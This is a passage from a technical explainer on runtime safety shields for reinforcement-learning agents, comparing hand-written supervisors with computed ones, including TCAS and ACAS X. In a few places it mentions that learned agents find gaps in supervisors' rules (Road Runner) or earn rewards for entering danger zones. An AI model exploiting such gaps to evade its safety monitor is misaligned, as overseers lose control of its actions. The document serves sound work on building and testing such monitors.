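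Shperberg and colleagues expect the effort to fall "at an exponential rate" as new mistakes become scarce. They do not test this claim, and it depends on how often each kind of mistake occurs. If a kind of mistake occurs *f* times per hour on average, the chance that it has not yet occurred after *t* hours is e^(−*ft*). If all kinds are equally common, the expected number still to be found falls exponentially. If some are much rarer than others, that number falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because the rare kinds take longer to appear.

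Suppose there are 30 kinds of mistake. Ten occur once every 100 hours on average, ten once every 10,000 hours, and ten once every million hours. The table shows how many rules the expert can expect to have written if every new kind needs one rule.

| Hours of driving | Rules written | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 21 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 26 | 5 |

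If each of the 30 kinds occurred once every 100 hours, the expert would almost certainly have finished within the first 1,000 hours. In the table, new rules become rarer per hour, but each tenfold increase in driving time still adds about five. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven two hours a day, would take 500 days to reach a million hours, so its owner would need someone ready to analyse crashes throughout that time.

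The published experiment was closer to the favourable case, because the simulator chose among the six scenarios with equal probability, whereas Shperberg and colleagues assume that real driving has a long tail of rare situations. They also found an avoidable crash that the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules did not prevent, in which a collision between two other cars pushed one into the agent's path.

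The effort would also stop shrinking if the fleet moved to a city with different hazards, or if the expert wrote rules that were too narrow and similar crashes kept happening. Rules that are too broad also add work, because someone has to find the safe actions they block. Each later rule may take longer to write, since the expert has to check it against more existing rules. This scheme requires at least one crash for every rule, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

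### Why the work continues after installation

Luo and colleagues note that chillers lose capacity over months or years as dirt and minerals build up, and recover it at once when someone cleans them. During the live experiments, engineers also made several changes to the software that turned the agent's settings into equipment commands. After such a change, a setting that used to be safe may have a different effect.

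Sensor readings drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensor. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F in the main pipe. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F and break the limit. The agent could gradually adjust because it trained on new data every day, but a hand-written rule that included the two-degree correction would stay wrong until someone edited it.

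Retraining the policy does not always require new rules. A valve's maximum rate of change or a car's braking distance stays the same whichever policy is in control. In Pong, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe by several agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the danger zone. But even an agent that has not been replaced can find a gap as it continues to learn, as happened in Road Runner. Thresholds chosen to suit a policy's habits, such as the 1.6-second headway rule, also need review.

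Engineers also cannot remove the supervisor once the agent seems to have learned. After mastering Pong, the agent still attempted a catastrophic action about once every 100 episodes. The attempts stopped only when Saunders and colleagues switched off learning and made the agent always choose its preferred action. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting what it had learned about the danger.

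Changing one rule can affect others. Relaxing a limit may remove a conflict but allow a command that engineers assumed was impossible when they wrote another rule. After each edit, they therefore need to rerun the tests for the whole supervisor, including tests of the situations that led to earlier rules. A technician who replaces a temperature sensor can use the written records for each rule to find the limits that depend on the sensor and have them checked before the plant restarts.

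## Computing a supervisor from a model

With a computed supervisor, or shield, engineers don't have to trace by hand how their rules affect each other. Instead, a program searches a model of the machine and its surroundings for every action that could make a violation unavoidable.

### Marking the dangerous states

The basic algorithm works backwards from the accident:

1. Mark every forbidden state.
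2. Go through the unmarked states. Mark a state if, whatever the agent does there, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass marks nothing new.
4. Permit an action only if every possible response to it leads to an unmarked state.

The unmarked states are the safe set. Each has at least one action that keeps the agent in the set, so an agent that starts there always has a permitted action. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the running time grows in proportion to the model's size.

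The wall robot from the section on testing is small enough to work through by hand if its top speed is reduced to three. At each step it still changes its speed by at most one, then moves as many cells as its new speed. It crashes if the move is longer than *d*, the number of free cells in front of it. In the table, (2, 3) means two free cells and a speed of three.

| Pass | States the program marks | Reason |
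|---|---|---|
| Start | The crash | Forbidden |
| 1 | (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3) | The robot crashes at the next step even if it brakes |
| 2 | (2, 3) | Braking leads to (0, 2), and any other action to a crash |
| 3 | None | The program stops |

From (2, 3), the robot can brake to a speed of two and cross both free cells without hitting the wall, but it is then in state (0, 2) and crashes on the next step. The next candidate, (3, 3), stays unmarked because braking takes the robot through (1, 2) and (0, 1) to a stop at the wall.

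A robot that takes a new speed *s* immediately moves *s* cells, then *s* − 1, and so on down to one cell before it stops. It travels *s*(*s* + 1)/2 cells in total, so the shield permits the new speed only if *d* is at least that large.

| Free cells | Highest new speed the shield permits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 5 | 2 |
| 6 or more | 3 |

The program can store the permitted actions for each state and look them up while the robot runs, so it does not need to find the formula.

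### Two hand-written rules for the same wall

A simpler rule would use the distance alone, such as "brake at 2 cells or less". Suppose the robot is in state (3, 3) and the policy keeps its speed. The rule does not fire, because three cells are free, so the robot moves to (0, 3). The rule now applies the brakes, but the robot still moves two cells and crashes. It could have stopped safely if it had braked one step earlier.

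"Brake at 5 cells or less" prevents every crash from a safe starting state. The policy can choose its speed only when at least six cells are free, which is enough room for the top speed. No shorter threshold works, because with a threshold of four, a robot in state (5, 3) could keep its speed and enter the unsafe state (2, 3).

However, this rule also stops slow robots that are in no danger. A robot that starts at rest six cells from the wall can accelerate to a speed of one, which takes it to (5, 1). The rule then brings it to a stop and keeps it there. If the charger is on the wall, the robot will never reach it. Under the computed rule, the robot can cover the six cells in four moves of one, two, two and one cells, and then stop. An engineer could also write the computed rule by hand, since it depends only on the braking distance.

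### Requirements that depend on the past

Some requirements cannot be checked from the machine's current state alone. In the water-tank example, the valve must keep each setting for three seconds, so the permitted actions depend on when the valve last changed. The program turns such a requirement into a small state machine, like the one for the jar rule, and pairs each of its states with each state of the tank. It then runs the marking algorithm on the pairs.

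For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues obtained 602 combined states and computed the shield in less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres and requires it to be open below four litres. The lower limit is four litres because a closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds, during which users can draw three litres, leaving one in the tank. The shields for their grid worlds and driving simulation took between 0.6 and 2 seconds to compute.

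They also proved that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. A vaguer model allows more such environments, so the shield blocks more actions. If the engineers knew only that an open valve lets in between one and five litres per second, the shield would have to forbid opening it when the tank holds more than 84 litres.

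### Assuming the worst

So far the robot's actions alone have determined the next state, because the wall does not move. Suppose instead that the floor is slippery and a moving robot may slide one cell further than intended at any step. The program has to assume that the robot slides whenever this would cause harm. The robot now needs two free cells to take a new speed of one, five for a speed of two, and nine for a speed of three. The number of dangerous states rises from four to seven.

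The same reasoning covers other moving objects. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a drone that delivered packages while a second drone flew nearby. In the model, the second drone was an opponent trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee held for anything that drone could do within the model. The shielded agent never violated the safety rule and learned in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions in training.

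Worst-case reasoning makes a shield too restrictive when a rare failure would defeat any useful plan. If the wall robot's brakes can fail at any step, the program must assume that they fail at every step. A robot that starts moving towards the wall will then hit it, so the shield permits only a speed of zero. Leaving brake failures out of the model would let the robot move again, but the guarantee would no longer cover those failures.

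### Setting a limit on risk

A probabilistic shield uses the chance of each failure. It permits an action if the agent could still keep the probability of a violation within the next *h* steps at or below a chosen limit. The number *h* is the horizon. The program calculates the risk of an action from the states it can lead to:

risk of action with *h* steps left = sum over next states of (probability of that state × lowest risk from there with *h* − 1 steps left)

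A forbidden state has a risk of 1. Any other state has a risk of 0 when no steps are left.

Suppose the robot on the slippery floor slides on 5 per cent of its moves. The table shows the risk of choosing two as its new speed and then driving as safely as possible.

| Free cells | Risk of a crash |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 9.75% |
| 4 | 0.25% |
| 5 | 0% |

With three free cells, the robot slides immediately with probability 0.05. It then reaches the wall at speed two and crashes at the next step. If it does not slide, it has one cell left, brakes to speed one, and crashes only if it slides on that move. The total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. With four free cells, it crashes only if it slides twice in a row, which has probability 0.0025. A 1 per cent limit on crash risk would therefore permit the new speed from four cells, while the worst-case shield requires five.

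The horizon has to be long enough for the accident to happen. With a horizon of one step, the calculated risk at three cells would be zero, because the robot does not crash until the second step. With an unlimited horizon, an event with a small probability at every step will almost certainly happen eventually, so the shield may be nearly as restrictive as a worst-case one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

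### How permitted risks add up

The risk limit applies to each decision separately, so it does not limit the risk of a whole run. The overview illustrates this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between a harmless action and a risky one. The probability of a violation within four steps must be at most 10 per cent, which the agent achieves if it takes the risky action no more than once. But the shield permits the risky action at every step, because the agent could still choose only harmless actions afterwards. If the risky action fails 6 per cent of the time (an invented figure), an agent that takes it four times has a 1 − 0.94⁴, or 22 per cent, chance of a violation.

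A shield could record past risks and permit the risky action only once. Such shields are harder to compute, and they restrict the agent because of earlier risks that did no harm. Banning the risky action would work in this example, but in other models a similar ban could leave the agent with no permitted action. The overview therefore accepts that risks can accumulate.

When a machine repeats a task, small risks can add up to a large one. If the robot on the slippery floor makes 400 approaches a day, each with a 0.25 per cent risk of a crash, it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one crash per day. To keep the daily risk at 1 per cent, each approach could carry a risk of at most about 0.0025 per cent. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to start from an acceptable accident rate and estimate how often the agent will take permitted risks.

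A fixed limit also causes trouble in states where every action exceeds it. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead. Their shield permits an action if

δ × risk of the action ≤ risk of the safest action

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.5, an action can be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a choice. But if the safest action has a 20 per cent risk, the shield also permits one with a 40 per cent risk. Where a risk-free action exists, it blocks every action with any risk at all. A designer can set a higher δ for particularly dangerous states, which limits the agent to actions closer to the safest one.

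Jansen and colleagues tested their method on the arcade game *Pac-Man* and on robots in a warehouse, and estimated the probabilities by observing the other moving characters. They counted how often a character took each direction, given the agent's direction from it and whether the agent was near or far. If a ghost turned left in 30 of 40 observations of the same kind, the model gives that turn a probability of 75 per cent. The shielded agents had fewer violations than unshielded ones and learned from far fewer games. The calculated risks are correct only if the characters keep behaving as they did when observed.

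### Positions and speeds between the cells

A real robot can be 5.8 cells from a wall. Brorholt and colleagues handle continuous quantities by dividing them into cells and treating each cell as one state. The rounding has to be cautious. If the program rounds 5.8 up to 6, the shield permits a new speed of three, and the robot hits the wall because it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells to stop. Rounding down to 5 limits the new speed to two. Smaller cells waste less space but increase the number of states.

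In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) instead write the requirements in terms of real numbers. Before deployment, a program checks that every situation has at least one action that meets all the requirements. If the check fails, people have to change the requirements or the system. While the robot runs, the shield replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

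Their simplest example is an agent on a line that must never go below position zero. An action *a* moves it from *x* to *x* + *a*. The printed rule says that if *x* is less than 1, *a* must be at least −1. This does not enforce the requirement, because an agent at 0.5 can still choose −0.8 and reach −0.3. The condition *x* + *a* ≥ 0 would enforce it, and the shield would then change −0.8 to −0.5.

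The printed rule is only an illustration, which Kim and colleagues describe as highly simplified. But it would pass their check, because some action always satisfies it. The check shows that the requirements always leave the agent an action, but not that they prevent the accident their author had in mind.

The check can find conflicts between requirements. To stop a robot from driving in circles, Kim and colleagues add a rule that it must not return to a region for a set number of steps. In a dead end, the collision rule may forbid the robot from going forward while the new rule forbids it from going back. The check can reveal this conflict before the robot gets stuck.

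For some requirements, such a check might never finish. Kim and colleagues avoid this by using only requirements for which the program can compute the relevant next values from the present ones. The relevant part of the robot's motion must therefore be known and not random. In their navigation task, each command turns the robot and then moves it by a chosen distance, so checking the next position is enough. Requirements for a robot that cannot stop immediately would also have to include its braking distance.

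Without a shield, the trained robot reached its target in 98.1 per cent of attempts and collided in 1.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues report that the shield made it safe with little effect on its success rate.

### Searching for a short program

Another way to handle continuous systems is to fix the form of the supervisor and let a computer search for the numbers. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of this called Aegis. Every Aegis shield has a simple backup controller that multiplies each measurement by a fixed number and adds the results to get a command. If the policy's command differs from the backup's by more than a threshold, the shield sends the backup's command instead.

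Their running example is a pendulum that has to stay within 30 degrees of upright and below 30 degrees per second. Aegis builds the shield in four steps:

1. It estimates the pendulum's motion by making small changes to the state and the command and recording the results. This gives a linear model, in which effects are proportional to their causes.
2. It uses a standard method from control theory to choose the backup controller's numbers.
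3. It calculates all the starting states from which the backup would keep the model within its limits forever. If this set does not include every starting state the pendulum may have, Aegis adjusts the numbers and tries again.
4. It runs the policy and backup together in simulation to find a threshold that prevents violations with few needless interventions.

The first backup controller failed for a pendulum starting at 20 degrees and 20 degrees per second. Aegis corrected this by changing the controller's two numbers from −1.902 and 1.000 to −1.913 and 0.989. It set the threshold at 0.22, so if the backup's command is 0.1 and the policy proposes 0.4, the difference of 0.3 exceeds the threshold and the pendulum receives 0.1.

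Shi and colleagues tested Aegis on eight simulated systems, including a quadcopter, a pole on a cart and a line of four cars. The policies violated the safety limits in an average of 7.9 per cent of runs without a shield and in none with Aegis. VRL, an earlier method by Zhu and colleagues, also prevented all violations. VRL predicts the next state and tests it with a longer formula, which contains measurements raised to the fourth power.

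| Average over the eight systems | VRL | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Added running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Interventions in 1,000 runs | 473 | 313 |
| Time to compute the shield | 337 s | 112 s |

Both methods compute their shields, so these figures do not show whether Aegis is faster or less intrusive than a hand-written supervisor. The reduction in interventions also varies widely between systems. In one of the two cart systems, interventions fell from 1,941 to 1,133, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the reduction in the average. For the line of cars, they fell only from 18 to 17.

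Aegis also made the systems slower to reach a steady state. The policies alone took an average of 13.3 steps, compared with 23.6 with the shield. The backup controllers alone took 25.1, so the shield removed most of the policies' speed advantage.

Step 3 proves only that the backup controller is safe in the estimated linear model. The evidence that a policy can safely deviate from the backup's commands by up to the threshold of 0.22 comes from simulated runs, not from a proof. When Shi and colleagues used random thresholds in another experiment, the systems violated their limits in 11.7 per cent of runs, more often than with no shield.

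The safety limits must also describe a region without holes or indentations, such as a range of angles and speeds. Aegis therefore cannot handle a requirement to steer around a pillar, because the safe region has a hole where the pillar stands.

### A tool that connects shields to learning software

The program Tempest computes a probabilistic shield as a table of permitted actions. Until recently, engineers had to write much of the software that loads this table into their training code. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Pranger and Könighofer presented TempestPy, a Python library that automates this step. They describe Tempest as the only available tool they know of that computes shields for probabilistic environments.

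TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. The user can then choose a risk limit without repeating the calculation. The library works with Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. TempestPy can give the agent a list of permitted actions or override the agent's unsafe choices. If no action meets the limit, the list contains only those with the lowest risk.

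The user still has to provide a safety property, a risk limit and a model written in PRISM, a specialised language. They also need to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. For the wall robot, this function would turn a reading of 5.8 cells into 5. An override also needs a replacement action.

Pranger and Könighofer automated the modelling step only for MiniGridSafe, their collection of simple grid worlds with slippery tiles and other moving characters. The software generates the PRISM model from the description of the grid, so the model matches the environment from the start and the user does not need a translation function. An engineer with a real robot has no such description.

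In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10 per cent chance of slipping in a fixed direction. Shielded agents with risk limits of 1 and 0.1 per cent learned early to reach the goal and fell into the lava only a few times. An unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but fell in throughout training. In the other test, the shield assumed that a patrolling opponent would act as harmfully as possible. The shielded agent learned to avoid the opponent, while the unshielded one kept getting caught. Each result is an average of five training runs in a small world, so the tests show that the software works there but provide little evidence about larger problems.

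### What people still have to write

People still choose every input to the program. For the wall robot, the table gives an example of each input and a mistake in it that could cause a crash.

| What people write | Example | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The robot must not hit the wall in front | The robot can also reverse into a wall behind it |
| Model | Braking lowers the speed by one at every step | Worn brakes sometimes have no effect |
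| Abstraction | Whole cells, with distances rounded down | Someone rounds to the nearest cell |
| Risk limit and horizon | 1 per cent over the next ten steps | The robot takes the permitted risk hundreds of times a day |

The abstraction is the simplified version of the world that the program uses. It must omit detail because the number of states grows as quickly as in the exhaustive checks described earlier. Three wall robots, each with 1,000 possible distances and four speeds, have 64 billion combined states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that current methods can handle billions of states but that real applications may need far more. TempestPy handles only small models because it stores every state individually. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace this with a more compact representation.

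Leaving out details that do not affect safety can make the safety model much smaller. In *Pac-Man*, the dots that the player has eaten affect the score but not the danger from the ghosts. Forty dots, each either eaten or not, have about a trillion combinations. Jansen and colleagues drop such details from the safety model, which in their experiments made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model. The learning agent still sees the dots. Someone has to decide which details are irrelevant, and can get it wrong. For example, a designer might leave out a warehouse robot's load because it seems to matter only for deliveries, even though a heavy load could double the robot's braking distance.

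The algorithm also assumes that the shield knows the current state. If a sensor reads six cells but the true value may be five, the shield should permit only speeds that are safe in both cases. Exact solutions to such problems can be impossible to compute, so the overview describes shields that permit only some of the safe actions.

### When the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee applies only while the world behaves as the model allows. Suppose the wall robot is in state (6, 2) and the policy chooses a new speed of three. The shield permits this, and the robot moves to (3, 3), where it has to brake. If the worn brakes have no effect at that step, the robot moves another three cells to (0, 3) and then crashes. The program worked correctly, but the model did not include brake failures.

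Alshiekh and colleagues make this limit explicit in their construction. They treat the calculation as a game between the agent and the environment, and count the game as won as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. After that, the shield may permit any action. This is reasonable for computing the shield, since no program can plan for behaviour that nobody described, but it would leave a physical robot unprotected just when something has gone wrong.

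Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs at least an approximate model. They argue that a model is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, because the shield needs some way to identify dangerous actions.

An engineer can at least add a check to help detect errors in the model. The check compares each new state with those the model allows and applies an emergency brake after a mismatch. If the robot is told to slow from three to two and still moves three cells, its new position contradicts the model. In this example, the check would detect the failure only at (0, 3), too late to prevent the crash. It would need to catch a smaller fault earlier, such as brakes that respond late while the robot is still far from the wall.

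## Hand-written and computed supervisors on the same job

Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison of hand-written and computed supervisors. Such an experiment would run the same learned agent under both kinds, with the same safety requirement and starting states. It would count missed hazards, needless interventions and completed tasks, and record how many hours of work each supervisor took.

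Existing studies don't compare hand-written supervisors with computed ones on the same job. Pranger and Könighofer tested agents with and without a shield, Brorholt and colleagues switched shields on at different times, and Shi and colleagues tested two computed supervisors against each other. These results show that a shield can be better than no supervisor, but not whether a few hand-written rules would have done as well.

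The closest evidence comes from aviation, where a hand-written system and a computed one both warn of mid-air collisions. Both advise human pilots, so neither supervises a learned policy.

### How TCAS and ACAS X choose an instruction

The hand-written system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger aircraft have carried since the 1990s. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If a collision threatens, TCAS issues an advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". The computed system, ACAS X, is its intended successor. MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped to develop both.

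Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe the main steps in TCAS:

1. It extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate the time to closest approach and the distance at which the aircraft will pass.
2. If both are small, an advisory is necessary.
3. It simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation.
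4. It picks the lowest vertical speed that gives enough separation.

The time in step 1 is the aircraft version of time to collision. Its threshold ranges from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude, according to *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Engineers added many more rules to these four simple steps to handle noisy sensors, pilots who respond slowly, several aircraft at once, and advisories that need strengthening or reversing.

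For ACAS X, engineers instead write a model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, with probabilities. They also set a cost for each unwanted event. A near mid-air collision, in which aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, has a large cost. An advisory has a small one. A program then works backwards from the time of a possible collision and calculates:

expected cost of an action = its own cost + sum over next states of (probability of that state × lowest expected cost from there)

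Suppose a near collision costs 10,000 points and an advisory costs 5. Without an advisory, the chance of a near collision is 0.1 per cent, so the expected cost is 10. An advisory would cut the chance to 0.01 per cent, for an expected cost of 5 + 1 = 6, so the program chooses the advisory. If the designers raise the cost of an advisory to 20, the total becomes 21 and the program chooses to do nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

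The calculation resembles the one for a probabilistic shield, but it has no fixed limit on risk. ACAS X allows some risk of a collision whenever avoiding it would require too many alerts.

In 2012 the calculation covered up to 10 million states, took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. The aircraft's computer reads from the table once per second.

The calculation can find rules that people missed. In a simplified version, if two aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, the best action is sometimes to delay the advisory until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. An engineer could write this rule by hand, but TCAS has no such delay, and the result surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

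### Revising TCAS after Überlingen

TCAS needed repeated corrections. Chludzinski (1999) reports that US airliners with more than 30 seats had to carry it from December 1993. The US aviation regulator then required a new version by December 1994 to correct a potential safety problem. The next version, Version 7, revised the tracking, logic and displays.

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had issued a "climb" advisory to one crew and a "descend" advisory to the other. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by changing the second crew's advisory to "climb". Its rules did not allow a reversal in that situation.

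Engineers proposed a change to the reversal rule in 2004, after European observations of the problem, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018). The change made a reversal easier to trigger when the aircraft stay within 100 feet of each other in altitude. *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) reports that crews frequently responded to the spoken instruction "adjust vertical speed" by manoeuvring in the wrong direction, so a second change replaced it with "level off".

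Both changes became part of version 7.1. FlightGlobal cites an analysis in which the estimated risk from the two faults in European airspace was equivalent to one mid-air collision every three years. The estimated interval rose to 12 years if every aircraft carried version 7.1.

Version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, 2013). One of the tests used 500,000 simulated encounters (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). Europe required the new version on large turbine aircraft from December 2015 (EUROCONTROL, *ACAS Guide*, 2025), more than 13 years after the collision.

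### Differences in risk and alerts

Several studies ran both systems on simulated or replayed encounters, and the table gives results from three of them. One, EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), compared TCAS 7.1 with ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft. It used European encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours.

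| Study | Safety gain of ACAS X over TCAS | Reduction in advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | 47% | 40% |
| Holland and colleagues | 59% | 50% or 59% |
| EUROCONTROL, all pilots follow advisories | 16–24% | about 60% |
| EUROCONTROL, one pilot does not | 47% | not given separately |

The American papers are not entirely consistent. Holland and colleagues give two figures for the reduction in advisories, and Kochenderfer and colleagues elsewhere give the safety gain as 54 per cent. The European safety gain is smaller when all pilots comply, but the European study used different traffic and a later version of ACAS X, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

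Holland and colleagues measured safety by dividing the chance of a near collision with the system in use by the chance without it. The result was 3.60 per cent for TCAS and 1.48 per cent for ACAS X. With either system, roughly half of the remaining near collisions would not have happened without the system's advisory. Designers of any supervisor that takes evasive action need to count the accidents it causes separately, because a lower total can hide them.

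The American figures for advisories are probably biased in favour of ACAS X because they come from more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. That sample includes many of TCAS's needless alerts but omits encounters where only ACAS X would have alerted. EUROCONTROL's sample included any recorded encounter that triggered an advisory from either system in simulation, and ACAS X still reduced advisories by about 60 per cent overall. The reduction matters because more than 80 per cent of TCAS alerts in the American data occurred during normal, safe operations.

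TCAS did better in some situations. In the 2012 study, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS for aircraft approaching parallel runways, an increase of more than a third, because its model did not include such approaches. In the European study, TCAS was slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. TCAS also issued an advisory in 97 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 85 per cent for ACAS Xa. The missing advisories all concerned aircraft converging very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety from their absence.

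*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* questions how such studies estimate risk. They usually simulate each encounter once, with a standard pilot, and correct for altimeter errors afterwards. This Dutch study instead varied sensor errors and pilot responses at random over many simulations. It found that the usual method often underestimated the risk of near collisions, and by more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS, so part of ACAS Xa's measured advantage may come from the method.

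Even if ACAS X has a real advantage, computing its logic may not account for all of it, because ACAS X also represents uncertainty about each aircraft's position, while TCAS works from single estimates. Engineers might narrow the gap by writing new rules that use the same information, but none of these studies tested that.

### What people still tuned in ACAS X

People chose the costs in ACAS X, and their first choices produced unacceptable behaviour. Holland and colleagues describe nine versions over fifteen months. After each version, the team compared the advisories with those of TCAS, listed what needed to improve and adjusted the costs.

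The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal in the same encounter infinite, which works like a hand-written rule to reverse at most once. The last version reversed its advisories about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

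Early versions also issued more disruptive climbs and descents than TCAS. The team therefore added a penalty that increased with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. After this change and an increase in the general penalty for alerts, ACAS X more often told pilots to level off, which many had been about to do anyway. The team also examined hundreds of encounters individually, because they could not tell from totals why a particular advisory would confuse a pilot.

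ACAS X supplements its computed table with some hand-written additions. The Dutch study mentions rules that stop two aircraft from choosing the same direction, and extra penalties that the system applies in flight, for example to prevent "descend" advisories near the ground.

The fifteen months of tuning and the six years for TCAS 7.1 are not directly comparable because they cover different work. The fifteen months ended with a prototype for a test flight. Formal research on ACAS X began in 2009, and Europe approved ACAS Xa in March 2025. The European Union (2025) now accepts either TCAS 7.1 or ACAS Xa on large aircraft. The ACAS X team could also use the requirements, recordings and lessons from decades of TCAS.

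Engineers can update ACAS X by computing and uploading a new table without changing the system's code, but they still have to validate the result. The version that EUROCONTROL tested in 2022 already contained a change to the original standard.

### Pilots are not learned policies

A supervisor that controls the machine carries out its own decision, but an advisory works only if a pilot follows it. In American radar data cited by the Dutch study, pilots followed only 62 per cent of initial climb and descend advisories, excluding parallel approaches. Validation studies combine two simulations to account for this:

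risk = *R* × risk if both pilots respond + (1 − *R*) × risk if one does not

Suppose the first risk is 1 per cent, the second is 10 per cent, and *R*, the probability of a response, is 0.9. The total risk is then 1.9 per cent. Halving the first risk with better logic reduces the total to 1.45 per cent, and so does raising *R* to 0.95. The Dutch study found that pilots who do not respond add much more risk than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa.

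A learned policy raises other problems because it proposes a new action many times a second, may have trained under the supervisor, and can learn to exploit gaps in the supervisor's rules. The aviation studies did not test these conditions. They support only the conclusion that, with a good model and years of tuning, a computed system can avoid more collisions than hand-written rules while interrupting people less often.

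### Car following with a computed safe set

A second case involves a learned policy, but its results are hard to compare with those of a hand-written supervisor. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to follow another car in simulated city traffic. Their supervisor, the robust action governor, replaces an unsafe acceleration with the nearest one that keeps the car in a precomputed safe set.

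The program computes this set by working backwards from forbidden states, as in the wall example, but it handles continuous distances and speeds. It assumes that the lead car accelerates or brakes at no more than 1.5 m/s², a limit taken from a standard city driving cycle. The following car can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s². The governor must keep the time headway between 1 and 2 seconds. (Below 5 m/s, the rule becomes a gap of 5 to 10 metres.)

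The agent with the governor did not violate these limits in 20 training experiments. An agent without it violated them often early in training and occasionally afterwards. Both agents started from a controller that aimed for a headway of 2.5 seconds, so the unsupervised car's early violations came from staying too far back, which is not necessarily dangerous.

Computing the full safe set requires repeating the backward calculation until the set stops changing. Li and colleagues stopped after ten steps, which cover five seconds of driving, and treated the result as an approximation. They do not report whether the set had stopped changing by then.

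The table compares this test with the rule-based supervisor that Kuutti and colleagues ran on a trained policy in 2019.

| | Robust action governor | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | City driving cycle | Highway, lead car at 17 to 40 m/s |
| Target headway | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Hardest braking by the lead car | 1.5 m/s² | Emergency braking |
| Decisions per second | 2 | 25 |
| Main result | No headway violations | No collisions in ten hours |

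"No violations" and "no collisions" are different criteria. The rule-based supervisor had no collisions, but it let the headway fall to 0.78 seconds, which would violate the governor's limits. The governor never had to handle an emergency stop.

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, a headway of 1.5 seconds is a gap of 30 metres. A lead car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 25 metres, which leaves the follower 55 metres to stop. The follower brakes at 3 m/s² and needs 67 metres, so it hits the lead car. The governor's proof covers only lead cars that brake at up to 1.5 m/s², so this collision does not contradict it. A designer could assume harder braking, but would then have to give the follower stronger brakes or a longer minimum headway.

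On a desktop computer, the governor took about 30 milliseconds on average to choose an acceleration, well within its half-second time step. At 25 decisions per second, it would have only 40 milliseconds for each, so an unusually slow calculation could miss the deadline. The hand-written rules need only two divisions and a few comparisons.

### Can anyone read it?

A reviewer can read a hand-written rule such as "brake when the headway falls below 1.6 seconds" and ask whether the number suits a wet road, which nobody can do with a 300-megabyte table. But hand-written rules also become hard to read as they accumulate. Kochenderfer and colleagues, for example, call the details of the hand-written TCAS logic "very complex".

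The ACAS X team reviewed its table by plotting slices of it. Each plot held most quantities fixed, such as both aircraft's vertical speeds, and coloured the remaining states by advisory. The plots show clearly where alerts begin, but each covers only one slice.

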